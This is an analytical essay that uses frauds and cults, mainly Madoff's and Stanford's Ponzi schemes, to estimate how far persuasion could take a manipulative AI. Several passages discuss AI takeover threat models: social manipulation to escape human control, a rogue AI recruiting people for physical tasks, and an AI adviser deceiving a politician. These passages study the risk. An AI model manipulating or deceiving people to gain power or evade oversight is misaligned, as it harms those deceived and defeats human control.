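# What Frauds and Cults Show About the Limits of Persuasion, for Humans and for AI

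## What the cases are asked to show

Frauds and cults get money, labour or obedience from people mainly by making them believe something. Three examples come up often in arguments about how far such persuasion can go. Bernard Madoff, a New York investment manager, ran the largest known Ponzi scheme until his arrest in 2008. Elizabeth Holmes dropped out of university at nineteen and raised a fortune for Theranos, a company whose blood-testing device did not do what its investors believed. Jim Jones, a preacher from Indiana, led a church called the Peoples Temple to Jonestown, a jungle settlement in Guyana. The movement ended there in 1978 with what Barker (2014) describes in *The Not-So-New Religious Movements* as the suicides and murders of over 900 members.

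None of them began with a great fortune or a public office, and none of them kept what they won. Madoff died in prison, Holmes went to prison, and Jones died alongside his followers. It is puzzling that people's belief in them brought them so much and then stopped working.

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) cite this record because they worry about a machine that could do the same or better. They draw opposite conclusions from the same cases about whether a manipulative AI could talk its way to great power.

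### Why an AI might start with words

The usual starting point is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a paper that argues against Bostrom's argument, names them: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, social manipulation would help an AI escape human control, win support and push people towards doing what it wants.

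According to the reading group, Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. Madoff and Jones were nowhere near that level, and a machine could be much more persuasive than either of them without reaching it.

Other writers think an AI could be dangerous with less persuasive power. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) traces this worry through several of them, including Kaj Sotala, who argued in 2018 that an AI could do catastrophic damage by manipulating only a few people in positions of power. If Sotala is right, the danger depends more on who the believers are than on how many there are.

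Persuasion matters in these arguments because an AI would need people to carry out physical tasks for it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a rogue AI, meaning one that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, would have to rely on humans for anything physical until robots are as dexterous and as common as humans. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the same scenario and collects remarks showing how seriously the industry takes it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that superhuman persuasion would probably arrive well before superhuman general intelligence. Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that very persuasive superintelligences would get the better of many people, perhaps including him.

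This argument has a gap, because Bostrom's own list includes hacking and economic productivity, and an AI that could steal or earn money would not need to persuade anyone to hand it over. An AI would have to start with persuasion only if it had no body, no money and no other way of getting either. Not every deal depends on persuasion, either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of a dictator who helps a rogue AI in exchange for technological or political advantages, which looks more like a purchase.

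The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a more basic doubt in a review of Bostrom's book, which *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Bostrom assumed that a large gain in intelligence would bring a correspondingly large gain in power, and he compared a superintelligent machine and a human to a human and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if they were more like an elephant and a mouse, since an elephant has a far bigger brain but does not rule over mice. Frauds and cults can help test this doubt for persuasion, because they give some idea of how much power a person can get by being unusually good at making others believe.

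### A floor or a ceiling

On one reading, the record sets a floor on what persuasion can achieve. If a person with no special powers could obtain billions of dollars by talking, a machine that merely matched that person could too. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a small edge over humans would be enough. It adds that an AI would have advantages no cult leader has had, since a god that really answers prayers is much easier to sell. It also concedes that adults are hard to convert, and that religions have grown largely through births, conquest and adoption.

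On the other reading, the record shows a limit that persuasion cannot pass. Many people have had strong reasons to become as persuasive as possible, yet even the most successful were eventually stopped, perhaps by things that had little to do with skill. A depositor who needs cash will ask for it however charming the manager is. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* mentions another such obstacle: some people are harder to persuade than others, so every attempt to recruit someone risks leaking part of the plan.

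The better reading depends on why the persuaders stopped, and finding that out requires care about what counts as persuasion.

### Persuasion alone

Persuasion alone means getting people to hand over money, labour or obedience through what one tells and shows them, true or false, without force, threats or resources one already had. These exclusions matter for the main cases because Madoff owned a respected brokerage firm and Jonestown had armed guards. Any part of the outcome that came from the firm's reputation or the guards' guns doesn't count as an effect of persuasion alone.

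This definition counts lies as persuasion, which not everyone would accept. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and calls it manipulation when someone gets around that process by deceiving them. That distinction is sensible for discussing democratic debate, but it would leave almost nothing to study in frauds. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, explicitly includes deception, along with relationship-building and mass persuasion, which better fits the worry about AI.

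A con artist ("con" is short for "confidence") gets money by winning a victim's trust with lies. Unlike a burglar, a con artist needs the victim's cooperation, and much of the skill is in making the victim feel that cooperating was their own good idea. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, describes some of the standard techniques in *Stopping Affinity Fraud in Your Community* (2023). One is the "phantom riches" tactic, in which the seller tempts the target with wealth that they want but cannot have.

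### How a Ponzi scheme works

A Ponzi scheme is a fraud in which the promoter, the person who runs it, pays earlier investors with later investors' money and calls the payments profit. For example, a promoter might promise a return of 20% a year and never invest any of the money.

Ann pays in $10,000, and the promoter spends all of it. A year later Ben pays in $10,000. The promoter sends $2,000 of Ben's money to Ann as her first year's profit, spends $6,000, and keeps $2,000 in the bank. Ann is pleased and tells her friends.

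At the start of the third year Carla, one of those friends, pays in $10,000, which brings the bank balance to $12,000. Ann asks for her original $10,000 and her second year's profit. The promoter pays her the $12,000 and has nothing left. Ben, who has seen Ann get her money, leaves his profit in the scheme to grow. By the end of that year Ben's statement shows $14,400 and Carla's shows $12,000. Nobody new has joined, so when Ben asks for his money, the promoter can't pay him and the scheme collapses.

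A newspaper could report any of several figures as the size of this fraud. The three investors paid in $30,000 altogether. The last statements showed a paper value of $26,400, which is what the victims believed they owned, including invented profits. Ann got back $14,000, so the net take, meaning money paid in minus money paid back before the end, was $16,000. In this example the promoter spent exactly that amount, so the promoter's share is also $16,000. Ben and Carla lost $20,000 between them, $4,000 of which went to Ann as profit.

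The example also shows why attracting more investors does not solve the promoter's problem. Each satisfied investor makes the next one easier to find, but each new deposit adds to what the promoter owes, and there are no earnings to pay it from. The SEC explains in its guidance on *Affinity Fraud* that the scheme collapses when new money runs out and existing investors demand to be paid.

Ann also recruited Carla for the promoter, and she was sincere. Affinity fraud, which spreads through an existing bond such as family, faith or ethnic community, depends heavily on people like her. The SEC's *Investor Alert* on the subject notes that many such frauds are Ponzi or pyramid schemes. The promoter often belongs to the group, or pretends to, and persuades a respected leader that the investment is sound. The leader then spreads the word and, according to the SEC's short definition of *Affinity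 Fraud*, often turns out to be a victim too.

The amount of money a con artist takes can be a poor measure of how well they persuade strangers. Suppose a con artist talks one pastor into a bad investment and the pastor's congregation follows. The total taken may be large, but the con artist has had only one successful conversation. The congregation invested because they trusted the pastor, who had built up that trust over years for other reasons.

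### Why "cult" is a disputed word

*Cult, New Religious Movement, or Minority Religion?* (2018), an essay on the website Erraticus, observes that in ordinary speech people reserve the word "cult" for religions they disapprove of, and that nobody calls Baptists or Catholics cultists. *The C word* (Thomas and Graham-Hyde, 2024) reports that researchers in sociology, anthropology and religious studies have consistently found the term unfit for purpose at best. Some scholars thought the matter closed in the 1980s, but documentary makers have kept using the term.

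Barker, a sociologist of religion, points out that the popular image of a cult includes financial rackets, violence and irresistible, irreversible brainwashing. Anyone who wants to find out whether a movement does these things has to define the movement without them. For example, someone who defines a cult as a group whose leader has irresistible control over its members cannot then use cults as evidence that such control exists.

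Many scholars therefore say "new religious movement", which for Barker means a religion whose members are mostly first-generation converts. That term has problems too. There is no agreed definition of religion, the Raelian movement describes itself as atheistic, and some of the "new" movements trace their teachings back hundreds of years. Barker holds that definitions are more or less useful rather than true or false, which seems right. For weighing persuasion, it is enough to define a cult as a group that demands exceptional devotion to a leader. This definition leaves open how the leader gets that devotion and whether it causes harm. Any harm is usually far less than at Jonestown. Inform, a British charity that gathers information on minority religions, had more than 4,500 organisations on file when Barker wrote, and very few of them have ended in mass death.

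### Superpersuasion

Superpersuasion is persuasive ability clearly beyond that of the most persuasive humans. It does not require being able to convince every person of every claim. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* imagines a politician whose AI adviser has repeatedly been right and then says that a longtime human aide is disloyal. The politician has no more reason to doubt this claim than the others. Such an AI might never be able to persuade anyone that 1+1=3, but it would not need that ability to convince the politician.

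On a narrow test, AI has already persuaded people more than human experts did. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and human persuaders argue for policy positions in text conversations with paid volunteers. The AI systems moved people's agreement 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than did elite competitive debaters, who included four world champions. None of the 318 estimates for individual human performances was above the AI average. The advantage seems to have come from how much information the AI systems gave. When the experimenters limited an AI to human typing speeds and message lengths, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

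This result should not be compared with Madoff's billions. The largest sum at stake in any conversation was a £1 bonus that participants could give to charity, and the AI persuaded them to give about 15 pence more than professional fundraisers did. Months later, most of the change in opinion had disappeared. The volunteers had also agreed to sit and listen, which may matter a great deal. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) gave some participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had shifted them by the equivalent of one percentage point on a yes-or-no question, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation shifted people by 21.

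Linch weighs the experiments against the modest effects of AI persuasion outside them and guesses that current systems are somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in the broad sense, but says this is a judgement call. The experiments do not measure whether an AI could get someone to hand over their savings and leave them there for years, or to give up a home and follow a leader abroad. Human persuaders have done both, and their record is still the main evidence on persuasion when the stakes are that high.

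The first step is to choose cases fairly, without taking only the famous ones, and to measure what each persuader obtained. The next is to identify what limited each of them, such as a shortage of new believers, a demand for cash or an outsider who checked. Only then is it worth asking which of those limits would also apply to an AI.

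## Choosing cases and measuring what was taken

A bank fraud and a jungle settlement have little in common on the surface, so comparing them means asking the same things about both. Five questions cover most of what matters:

1. What did people hand over, after subtracting what they got back?
2. How many people did so, and what share were they of everyone the deceiver approached?
3. What besides persuasion was at work?
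4. How long did it last, and who or what ended it?
5. What could the deceiver do afterwards that had been impossible before?

People in a cult may give years of unpaid work and get back meals, a bed and company, so their losses won't always be measured in dollars.

We usually don't know what share of the people approached said yes, though that would be very useful. A con artist who wins over 100 people out of 200 is far more persuasive than one who wins over 100 out of a million, even if both take the same amount. But people who turned down an investment have no losses to report, so they rarely show up in court records.

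Money and followers are also not the same as power. A promoter who takes in $10 million and pays most of it to earlier investors may be able to do little more than before.

### Four ways to count the money

Suppose six people each pay $100,000 into a Ponzi scheme whose promoter claims to double money every two years. Two years later, each has a statement showing $200,000 and withdraws $100,000. Four impressed neighbours then pay in $100,000 each. After two more years, every account has supposedly doubled, but the promoter has run out of cash and the scheme collapses.

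The last statements show a paper value of $2 million. The ten investors paid in $1 million and the early ones withdrew $600,000, which leaves a net take of $400,000. The promoter spent $300,000 of that on an office, staff and sales commissions, so the promoter's share is $100,000. This is a twentieth of the $2 million that a newspaper could report as the size of the fraud.

Paper value measures how much money people believed they had. That belief can matter a lot to someone who retires early because of an account statement, but nobody ever had the money. The total paid in is easier to find in court papers, though it counts the same dollar twice if an investor withdraws and reinvests it. Net take best measures how much wealth changed hands, and the promoter's share best measures what the promoter gained from the deception.

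### Why famous cases mislead

People remember a fraud because it was huge, lasted for decades or ended horribly. Anyone who studies persuasion through famous cases has therefore picked them by their results, and will overestimate what a con artist usually gets. Famous cases can also mislead about causes. Even if every famous con artist were charming, that would show little about the value of charm unless the con artists who failed were less charming, and there are few books about the ones who failed.

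The famous cases can still show the least that persuasion is capable of, since one real example is enough, however unusual. Judging how likely a persuader is to reach that level also requires the ordinary cases.

Good data exist on ordinary Ponzi schemes. In *Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?*, Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues (2015) complained that most knowledge of these schemes came from a few sensational stories, and collected 376 Ponzi and pyramid schemes that the SEC prosecuted between 1988 and 2012. In the table below, a quarter of the schemes fall below the lower quartile and a quarter above the upper quartile.

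| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money paid in | $5.1 million | $14.7 million | $39 million | $208 million |
| Number of investors | 67 | 150 | 550 | 3,127 |
| Paid in per investor | $35,000 | $87,700 | $180,700 | $431,200 |
| Taken by the promoter | $1.0 million | $2.3 million | $7.0 million | $13.4 million |
| Promoter's share of money paid in | 1.2% | 13.2% | 34.0% | 22.8% |
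| Duration in years | 1.8 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 4.3 |

Typically, a promoter persuaded about 150 people to hand over $14.7 million in total, kept going for three years and made a couple of million dollars. More than half of the promoters worked alone. The returns they promised were often fairly modest, with half of the promoters offering a minimum of 12% a year or less. These numbers come from the SEC's court filings and press releases, which Deason and colleagues warn may be incomplete or reflect what SEC officials wanted the court to see.

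### A few schemes hold most of the money

The average scheme in the table took in 14 times as much as the median one, so a few enormous schemes must account for most of the money. Statisticians call this a heavy tail.

The table lets us estimate roughly how much of the money went to the largest schemes. The 376 schemes took in about $78 billion in total, which is 376 times the average. The smallest 94 took in at most $5.1 million each, the next 94 at most $14.7 million each, and the next 94 at most $39 million each, for a combined total of no more than about $5.5 billion. The smallest three quarters of the schemes therefore took in at most about 7% of the money, and the largest quarter took in at least about 93%.

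A newer list has the same shape. Maglich (2024), in *Ponzi Schemes Hit 7-Year High In 2023*, added 66 schemes to a running count that then stood at 1,108 since 2008, with an average size of more than $70 million. The average varies widely from year to year. It fell from $94.1 million in 2022 to $28 million in 2023, while the median rose from $8.5 million to $10 million. The typical scheme hadn't shrunk, but the largest ones had. Five of the schemes discovered in 2022 had each involved at least $400 million, whereas the largest in 2023 involved $145 million.

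Two large schemes, Bernard Madoff's and Allen Stanford's, also raise the average in the longer record. Ponzitracker's *Ten Years After Madoff, Updated Ponzi Database Shows Schemes Are Thriving* lists 811 schemes totaling more than $58 billion for 2008 to 2018, an average of about $72 million each. Maglich (2020) reports in *Ponzi Schemes Surge in 2019* that the 2008 schemes had raised over $23 billion, most of it Madoff's, and that the scheme run by Stanford, a banker, added $7 billion in 2009. Without Stanford's scheme and the 40 schemes from 2008, the average falls to about $36 million.

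The average depends mostly on whether the years it covers include a fraud as large as Madoff's, so it is a poor guide to how much the next promoter will get.

### What went with larger and longer schemes

Deason and colleagues also tested whether certain features of a scheme were associated with its success, holding the others constant. Each additional kind of social tie between the promoter and the victims, such as a shared religion or ethnic background, was associated with a scheme lasting about 20% longer, and targeting elderly people with one lasting about 35% longer. Schemes advertised through mass media were about 40% shorter, perhaps because strangers are slower to trust and because regulators can see the advertisements too. Schemes run by promoters previously convicted of financial fraud were about 27% shorter. That doesn't suggest that con artists improve with practice, though the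 authorities may have watched these promoters more closely.

Size was harder to explain. Schemes that paid others to recruit investors raised about 60% more money, but this is hard to interpret because a scheme that is already large can better afford recruiters. No other feature, including affinity ties, was clearly related to size.

All the features together explained about 13% of the variation in how long schemes lasted and less than 2% of the variation in how much they raised. Other factors must mostly explain why a few schemes became enormous. Skill could be one, since nobody measured how persuasive the promoters were, but luck could also produce a few enormous schemes. Suppose 1,024 equally persuasive promoters each start with $1 million of investors' money, and every year half of the remaining schemes collapse while the other half double in size. After ten years, one promoter is left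 with about $1 billion and looks exceptionally skilled.

False paperwork also seems to help promoters. *The role of accounting in Ponzi schemes* (Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2021) examined the fake accounts and audits that some of them show to investors. According to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, schemes with false audit reports were about 40% less likely to be detected, and investors who saw false financial statements put in about 30% more each. The SEC had caught every scheme in the original sample, so "less likely to be detected" presumably means that detection took longer.

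Much of what a promoter gains this way is trust that other people earned, though the lie is the promoter's own. Investors trust an audit report, just as a congregation trusts its pastor, because real auditors have spent a long time making such reports worth trusting.

### The frauds and failures that no list includes

Every list of frauds leaves out those that nobody detected, and counts of the detected ones differ. Phelps (2024), who uses The Ponzi Scheme Blog to track news reports, found at least 115 new schemes in 2023, while Maglich counted 66. Maglich generally excludes schemes of less than $1 million and those based outside the United States. Phelps adds that many schemes end without anyone reporting them to the authorities.

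The missing frauds could distort the record in either direction. If most of them were small, the typical fraud is even smaller than the typical one in the table. If some promoters were skilled enough never to get caught, the known cases understate what the best can do. The second possibility seems less worrying for Ponzi schemes, because a large one that runs out of cash leaves thousands of angry investors. A large scheme that nobody has noticed is probably still running, or its promoter paid everyone back. Other kinds of fraud can end without attracting as much attention.

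The lists also leave out would-be fraudsters who failed immediately. If someone offers a fake investment to twenty acquaintances and they all refuse, there are no victims, and the SEC has little reason to investigate. There may be many such people. If 1,000 people try to start a fraud and ten succeed, a database of only those ten will make fraud look easier than it is.

This missing group matters more in an argument about persuasion than it does to a regulator. The SEC wants to know which schemes are doing harm, and failed schemes do very little. But anyone who wants to know how reliably a skilled talker can persuade strangers to hand over their savings also needs the refusals, which a sample of only promoters who found investors can't provide.

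### Taking away everything except persuasion

In some cases it is hard to tell how much of the result came from persuasion. A useful test is to imagine the same person making the same claims without the real credentials, bribes, armed guards or isolation, and to ask how much of the result would remain. Only that part is evidence about persuasion alone.

The test counts a false credential, such as a forged diploma, as persuasion, but not a real one, such as a position at the head of a respected firm. Likewise, a promoter who invents an auditor is deceiving people, but one who pays a real auditor to sign false accounts has bought an accomplice, who knows what is going on and hasn't been deceived.

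Because nobody can rerun history without the bribes, the best substitute is a comparison, such as the same person's results in two places, only one of which offered the extra help. Stanford's career provides such a comparison.

Stanford was a Texan whose fitness clubs had failed. In 1985 he opened a bank on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, which he later moved to Antigua and renamed Stanford International Bank. It sold certificates of deposit, which pay a fixed interest rate for a fixed period, and offered higher rates than American banks did. The bank told customers that it put their money into safe investments it could sell quickly. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Allen Stanford Sentenced to 110 Years in Prison*, it did this with only about 10–15% of its assets. Stanford diverted billions of dollars to his own companies and used new depositors' money to pay those who were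 leaving.

The size of this fraud depends on the measure. The Justice Department describes it as a $7 billion scheme. *Receiver's Motion for Approval of Interim Distribution Plan* (Sadler, Powers and Arlington, 2013), written by lawyers for the official appointed by a court to recover the money, reports that the bank's records showed about $7.2 billion owed to depositors when it closed, including more than $1.3 billion of invented interest. The net take was therefore at most about $5.9 billion, which is also what the sentencing court ordered Stanford to pay. The closest figure for Stanford's own share is $1.8 billion, about a quarter of the $7 billion, which the bank had recorded as loans to him that he had no way of repaying.

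Persuasion clearly helped Stanford International Bank take its victims' money. The Joint Liquidators' *JLs Report to Creditors 14 March 2022* (2022) counts about 17,000 victims, and they handed over their money because of what they heard from the bank's salespeople and read in its brochures. In testimony to the House Financial Services Committee (2013), one family said it had compared several firms before choosing Stanford's. The advisers' enthusiasm and excellent credentials had impressed them, as had the firm's high public profile. The family did not know that the advisers earned such large commissions for selling the certificates that people inside the firm called them "Bank Crack".

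But Stanford also paid for help. Leroy King, the head of Antigua's financial regulator, took about $521,000 in cash from him, as well as Super Bowl tickets and flights on private jets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Defendant Sentenced in $7 Billion Investment Fraud Scheme*. The SEC began investigating Stanford around 2005 and asked King's agency for help. King falsely replied that the agency had no authority to help. He also passed the SEC's confidential messages to Stanford, as Judge Clement (2015) recounts in *United States of America v. Robert Allen Stanford*.

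Stanford also bribed the bank's auditor, and used the same one for 16 years. In the appeal of two of Stanford's accountants, *United States of America v. Mark Kuhrt; Gilbert T. Lopez, Jr*, Elrod (2015) summarises testimony that one of them had called the auditor the closest thing they could get to a rubber stamp. In 2006 an employee who checked the bank's books could verify only 8% of its assets. The firm eventually issued the employee's report without that figure.

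Stanford's time in Montserrat gives some idea of how he would have done without a friendly regulator. In 1990, about five years after he opened the bank, the island's government told him that it intended to revoke his licence because of violations. He moved to Antigua, where the bank survived until February 2009. The comparison is rough, since the two islands differed in other ways and Stanford had more experience by the time he moved. But he sold much the same product with much the same claims in both places, and he lasted more than three times as long in Antigua, where the regulator was on his side.

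An honest answer from King in 2005 might also have saved depositors a lot of money. By the end of that year, Stanford had taken more than $850 million out of the bank. If the $1.8 billion in supposed loans is a fair measure of the total he took, he took about half of it after the SEC started asking questions.

The SEC's record is further evidence that Stanford's success did not depend entirely on persuasion, because he never convinced the agency's examiners. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General (2010), the Fort Worth office had known since 1997 that he was probably running a Ponzi scheme. Talking Points Memo's *Report Finds Catastrophic Failure By SEC In Stanford Ponzi Case* relates that examiners looked at his business four times over the next eight years and concluded each time that the certificates could not be legitimate. The enforcement staff made no serious effort to pursue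 him until 2005. The bank stayed open for about twelve years after the examiners first identified the likely fraud.

So Stanford's billions fail the test as evidence of persuasion alone, but his ability to win depositors passes. Customers were still buying certificates on the day the SEC sued him, months after new deposits had stopped covering the bank's payouts. Without the bribes and the SEC's inaction, he would probably have had far fewer years to find customers.

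However, Stanford paid for much of this protection with his depositors' money. He used it to bribe King and to lend money to the Antiguan government, which gave him the title "Sir". He was not good at turning the deposits into more money, and his other businesses lost hundreds of millions of dollars. But Stanford, a failed fitness-club owner, had bought real influence over the government of a small country with money that people gave him because they believed what he told them.

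## Bernard Madoff's fraud, measured

Bernard Madoff was a respected financier, whereas Stanford had to buy the look of one. Madoff founded his brokerage, Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities, in 1960. By 2001 it was one of the top three market makers in Nasdaq stocks, according to Institutional Investor's *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How* (2001). A market maker is a dealer who stands ready to buy or sell a share at any time and earns the small gap between its buying and selling prices. The market-making business was genuine, and Madoff had also served as chairman of Nasdaq.

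Madoff managed other people's money on the side, and this part of his firm was a Ponzi scheme. His early clients included his father-in-law and his father-in-law's own clients, and word then spread among wealthy Jewish families and charities. Harry Markopolos, a Boston investment analyst who spent more than eight years trying to get the SEC to stop Madoff, later admitted that he had missed this spread. He told Congress that he had paid more attention to Europe, where Madoff's investors were royal families, old money and the newly rich (Markopolos, 2009, *Testimony of Harry Markopolos*).

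### A safe investment that was too safe

Madoff called his strategy "split-strike conversion". He said he bought shares in 30 to 35 large American companies, which together would move roughly in line with the S&P 100 share index, and used options to limit the risk. A put option pays its owner if the index falls below a set level, so it works like insurance. A call option pays its owner if the index rises above a set level. Madoff said he bought puts and sold calls, and that the income from the calls covered most of the cost of the puts.

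Suppose a client has $100 in shares, a put that starts paying at $95 and a call that starts costing money at $105. If the market falls by 20% in a month, the client loses only $5, and if it rises by 20%, the client gains only $5. But if it falls by 3%, the client loses $3, since neither option takes effect. Other managers have used this strategy. It limits large gains and losses, but a client should still have plenty of losing months.

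Bernard and Boyle, in *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns* (2009), studied the monthly results of Fairfield Sentry, a feeder fund, which collected clients' money and passed it to Madoff. From December 1990 to October 2008, it reported an average return of 10.59% a year. That isn't outlandish, since the S&P 500 index returned 9.64%. But the fund's returns varied strangely little. Their standard deviation, a measure of how far they strayed from the average, was 2.45% a year, compared with 14.28% for the index.

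Investors often combine these two numbers in the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset such as Treasury bills, divided by the standard deviation. Fairfield Sentry beat the safe rate by about 6 percentage points a year, which gives a Sharpe ratio of 2.47. When Bernard and Boyle ran the split-strike strategy on actual market data, they got 0.657, even with option prices that favored the strategy. More realistic prices lowered the annual return by about another 5 percentage points.

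Madoff offered unexciting returns, so cautious people and institutions could invest a great deal without feeling greedy. A promoter who offers to double people's money attracts gamblers and suspicion. Markopolos thinks the complexity of the options strategy also helped Madoff, because most clients wouldn't have understood it and would have been embarrassed to say so.

### Other people did the selling

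Madoff did not have to find most of his victims himself. *Messages from the SIPA Trustee's Chief Counsel, David J. Sheehan* (2017) reports that about 69% of the losses were in feeder fund accounts. According to an investor's email in the SEC's files, the feeder funds sponsored products that Madoff managed, and he charged them only brokerage commissions.

This let the feeder funds charge their own clients high fees. A fact sheet from Fairfield Greenwich, the company behind Fairfield Sentry, lists a management fee of 1% a year and a performance fee of 20% of profits, on assets of $7.0 billion. If the fund reported a 10% profit before fees, those terms would bring in about $210 million in a year. The profits were invented, so the fees came out of customers' deposits.

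Markopolos saw this generosity as a warning sign. The finance professor Varma found it the most interesting part of his analysis, since an honest manager with such results would have no reason to give up the usual hedge fund fees. When Institutional Investor's reporter asked about it in 2001, Madoff said his firm was "perfectly happy making the commissions" and had no wish to deal with marketing or investors. But the arrangement makes obvious sense for a Ponzi scheme, because it gave the people best placed to check on Madoff a strong reason to keep sending him money.

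Madoff also pretended not to want investors' money. In 2002 Markopolos met with 14 French and Swiss private banks and funds of funds (funds that invest in other funds). Each boasted that Madoff would still take its money even though he had closed his fund to new investors.

Some of these professionals accepted unusual limits on what they could check. In notes included in the SEC's *Requested Files* (2001), Markopolos gives a second-hand account of a London fund of funds that asked to send in accountants from a major firm. Madoff's side replied that, for reasons of secrecy, only his brother could audit the results. The fund still invested over $200 million of its clients' money.

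### From $65 billion to $20 billion

Press accounts usually put the fraud at about $65 billion, which is its paper value. The customers' last statements, dated November 30, 2008, showed $64.8 billion, and customers argued in court that they had valid claims to that amount. According to NBC New York, Judge Burton Lifland ruled that the firm owed them only what they had invested, because Madoff had never bought the securities on the statements. An appeals court upheld this way of calculating claims, according to Justia's summary of *In Re: Bernard L. Madoff* (2011).

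Irving Picard, the court-appointed trustee responsible for recovering the money, subtracted each customer's withdrawals from their deposits. In *Statement of Irving H. Picard* (2009), he counted 4,903 accounts that were active when the fraud ended. Of these, 2,335 had lost about $21.2 billion in total. The other 2,568, slightly over half, had withdrawn more than they deposited.

A payment in February 2026 provides a check on the total. Picard paid customers more than $253 million, or 1.302% of each allowed claim, according to SIPC (2026), the body that protects customers of failed American brokerages. Dividing $253 million by 0.01302 gives about $19.4 billion. That covers only the 768 accounts still receiving money, since Picard had already paid most of the smaller claims in full. The trustee's website, Madoff Recovery Initiative (2026), puts all allowed claims at $20.3 billion, including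 those he has paid off.

Allowed claims measure losses imperfectly, because some customers never filed and legal settlements raised or lowered some claims. But about $20 billion is a fair estimate of the principal lost, less than a third of the headline number.

The February payment also shows how concentrated the losses were. The 768 accounts hold about 96% of the total claim value. The largest payment was $31.9 million, which implies a claim of about $2.4 billion, almost certainly from a feeder fund.

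The net take across all customers was less than $20 billion, because part of the money some customers lost went to others who came out ahead. The most successful seems to have been an investor named Jeffry Picower, whose estate later gave up about $7.2 billion. If he had withdrawn roughly that much in profit, the net take was at most about $13 billion, and other customers' profits would reduce it further.

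### Why one fund paid 73% and another 94%

By August 21, 2026, the trustee had recovered or reached agreements to recover about $15.485 billion, according to the Madoff Recovery Initiative. Much of it came from people and funds that had withdrawn money before the fraud collapsed. Picower's estate paid the trustee $5 billion of its $7.2 billion, the Tremont group of feeder funds paid just over $1 billion, and two Kingate funds agreed to pay $860 million. Customers with claims still open have received 72.848% of the amount of their claims, plus up to $500,000 each from SIPC.

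The US government ran a separate fund and announced the fund's last payment in December 2024. According to the Justice Department, the fund paid $4.3 billion to 40,930 victims in 127 countries and brought their total recoveries to 93.71% of their losses.

The two percentages cover different groups of people. The trustee pays only those who had an account with Madoff's firm, and he denied 10,734 claims because the claimants had none. The Justice Department also compensated people who had lost money indirectly, and most of those paid in its last round were small investors who had lost less than $500,000. The trustee's percentage also leaves out SIPC's advances and the customers he has already paid in full. When both are included, customers with allowed claims have received about 76% of the total. Adding the two funds together would not show that nearly everything came back, because a feeder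 fund and its clients may have claimed for the same lost dollars.

### What Madoff kept

The Justice Department's fund shows roughly how much money the authorities could find in Madoff's possession. About $2.2 billion came from Picower's estate and $1.7 billion from the bank JPMorgan Chase. About $400 million came from everyone else, including $75 million from the family of Carl Shapiro, another investor, so Madoff, his brother Peter and their accomplices supplied roughly $325 million at most. The estates of Madoff's two sons and one son's widow later gave up about $23 million more.

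The authorities recovered only what was left after the family had lived well for decades. Madoff also received commissions for trades that never happened. SEC examiners noticed in 2004 and 2005 that his secretive investment business made much more money than his famous market-making operation, so the fraud may have been supporting the honest firm by then. But even if Madoff's share was several times what the authorities recovered, it was a small part of the $20 billion. Picower, a customer, probably got more from the fraud than Madoff did.

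### Six complaints

The SEC had many chances to stop Madoff. Its inspector general, H. David Kotz, told the Senate that the agency received six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008 (*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, 2009).

| Date | Source | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Information about an unregistered investment company | It offered "100%" safe investments and placed all the money with Madoff |
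| 2000, 2001 and 2005 | Harry Markopolos | The returns were impossible; the 2005 version listed about 30 red flags |
| May 2003 | A hedge fund manager | Nobody could reproduce the returns, and the option trades seemed too large |
| April 2004 | Another firm's internal emails, which SEC examiners found | Madoff could not be trading options as he described |
| October 2005 | An anonymous investor | The firm was very secretive, and the investor had withdrawn over $5 million |
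| December 2006 | A "concerned citizen" | Madoff had mixed a wealthy client's assets with his own firm's funds |

Markopolos began investigating Madoff because his employer wanted to sell a copy of Madoff's product. He tried to work out from a one-page marketing document where the profits could be coming from. They did not seem to come from share prices, since the correlation between Madoff's returns and the S&P 500 was only 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Markopolos would have expected 0.3 to 0.6. The profits couldn't have come from dividends either, because those were less than 1% a year.

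The options market was also too small for the strategy Madoff described. He claimed to sell calls covering the full value of his shares. On May 2, 2000, all the S&P 100 calls outstanding on the Chicago exchange covered about $7.9 billion of shares. Markopolos believed Madoff was managing between $3 billion and $7 billion this way, so he would have needed between a third and nearly all of those calls, and other traders would have noticed.

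Madoff had a possible reply, because his strategy supposedly relied almost entirely on options he traded privately with banks rather than on an exchange. But private trades also need someone on the other side. The 2004 emails called it inconceivable that he could find anyone to take it, and Varma notes that trades of this size would have exceeded the limits banks set on dealings with any one firm.

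This argument showed that Madoff was lying about his method, but not that he was running a Ponzi scheme. He might have been making real profits by front-running, which means trading ahead of his brokerage customers' orders. Markopolos took this possibility seriously until his trip to Europe in 2002. A front-runner would not want more money to invest, because the extra money would lower his returns and raise the risk of getting caught, whereas a Ponzi scheme always needs more. In 2009 Markopolos told Congress that he had proved the fraud mathematically in less than four hours. He was more careful in his 2001 notes, where he wrote that he had no hard evidence, "just suspicions".

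### The phone call nobody made

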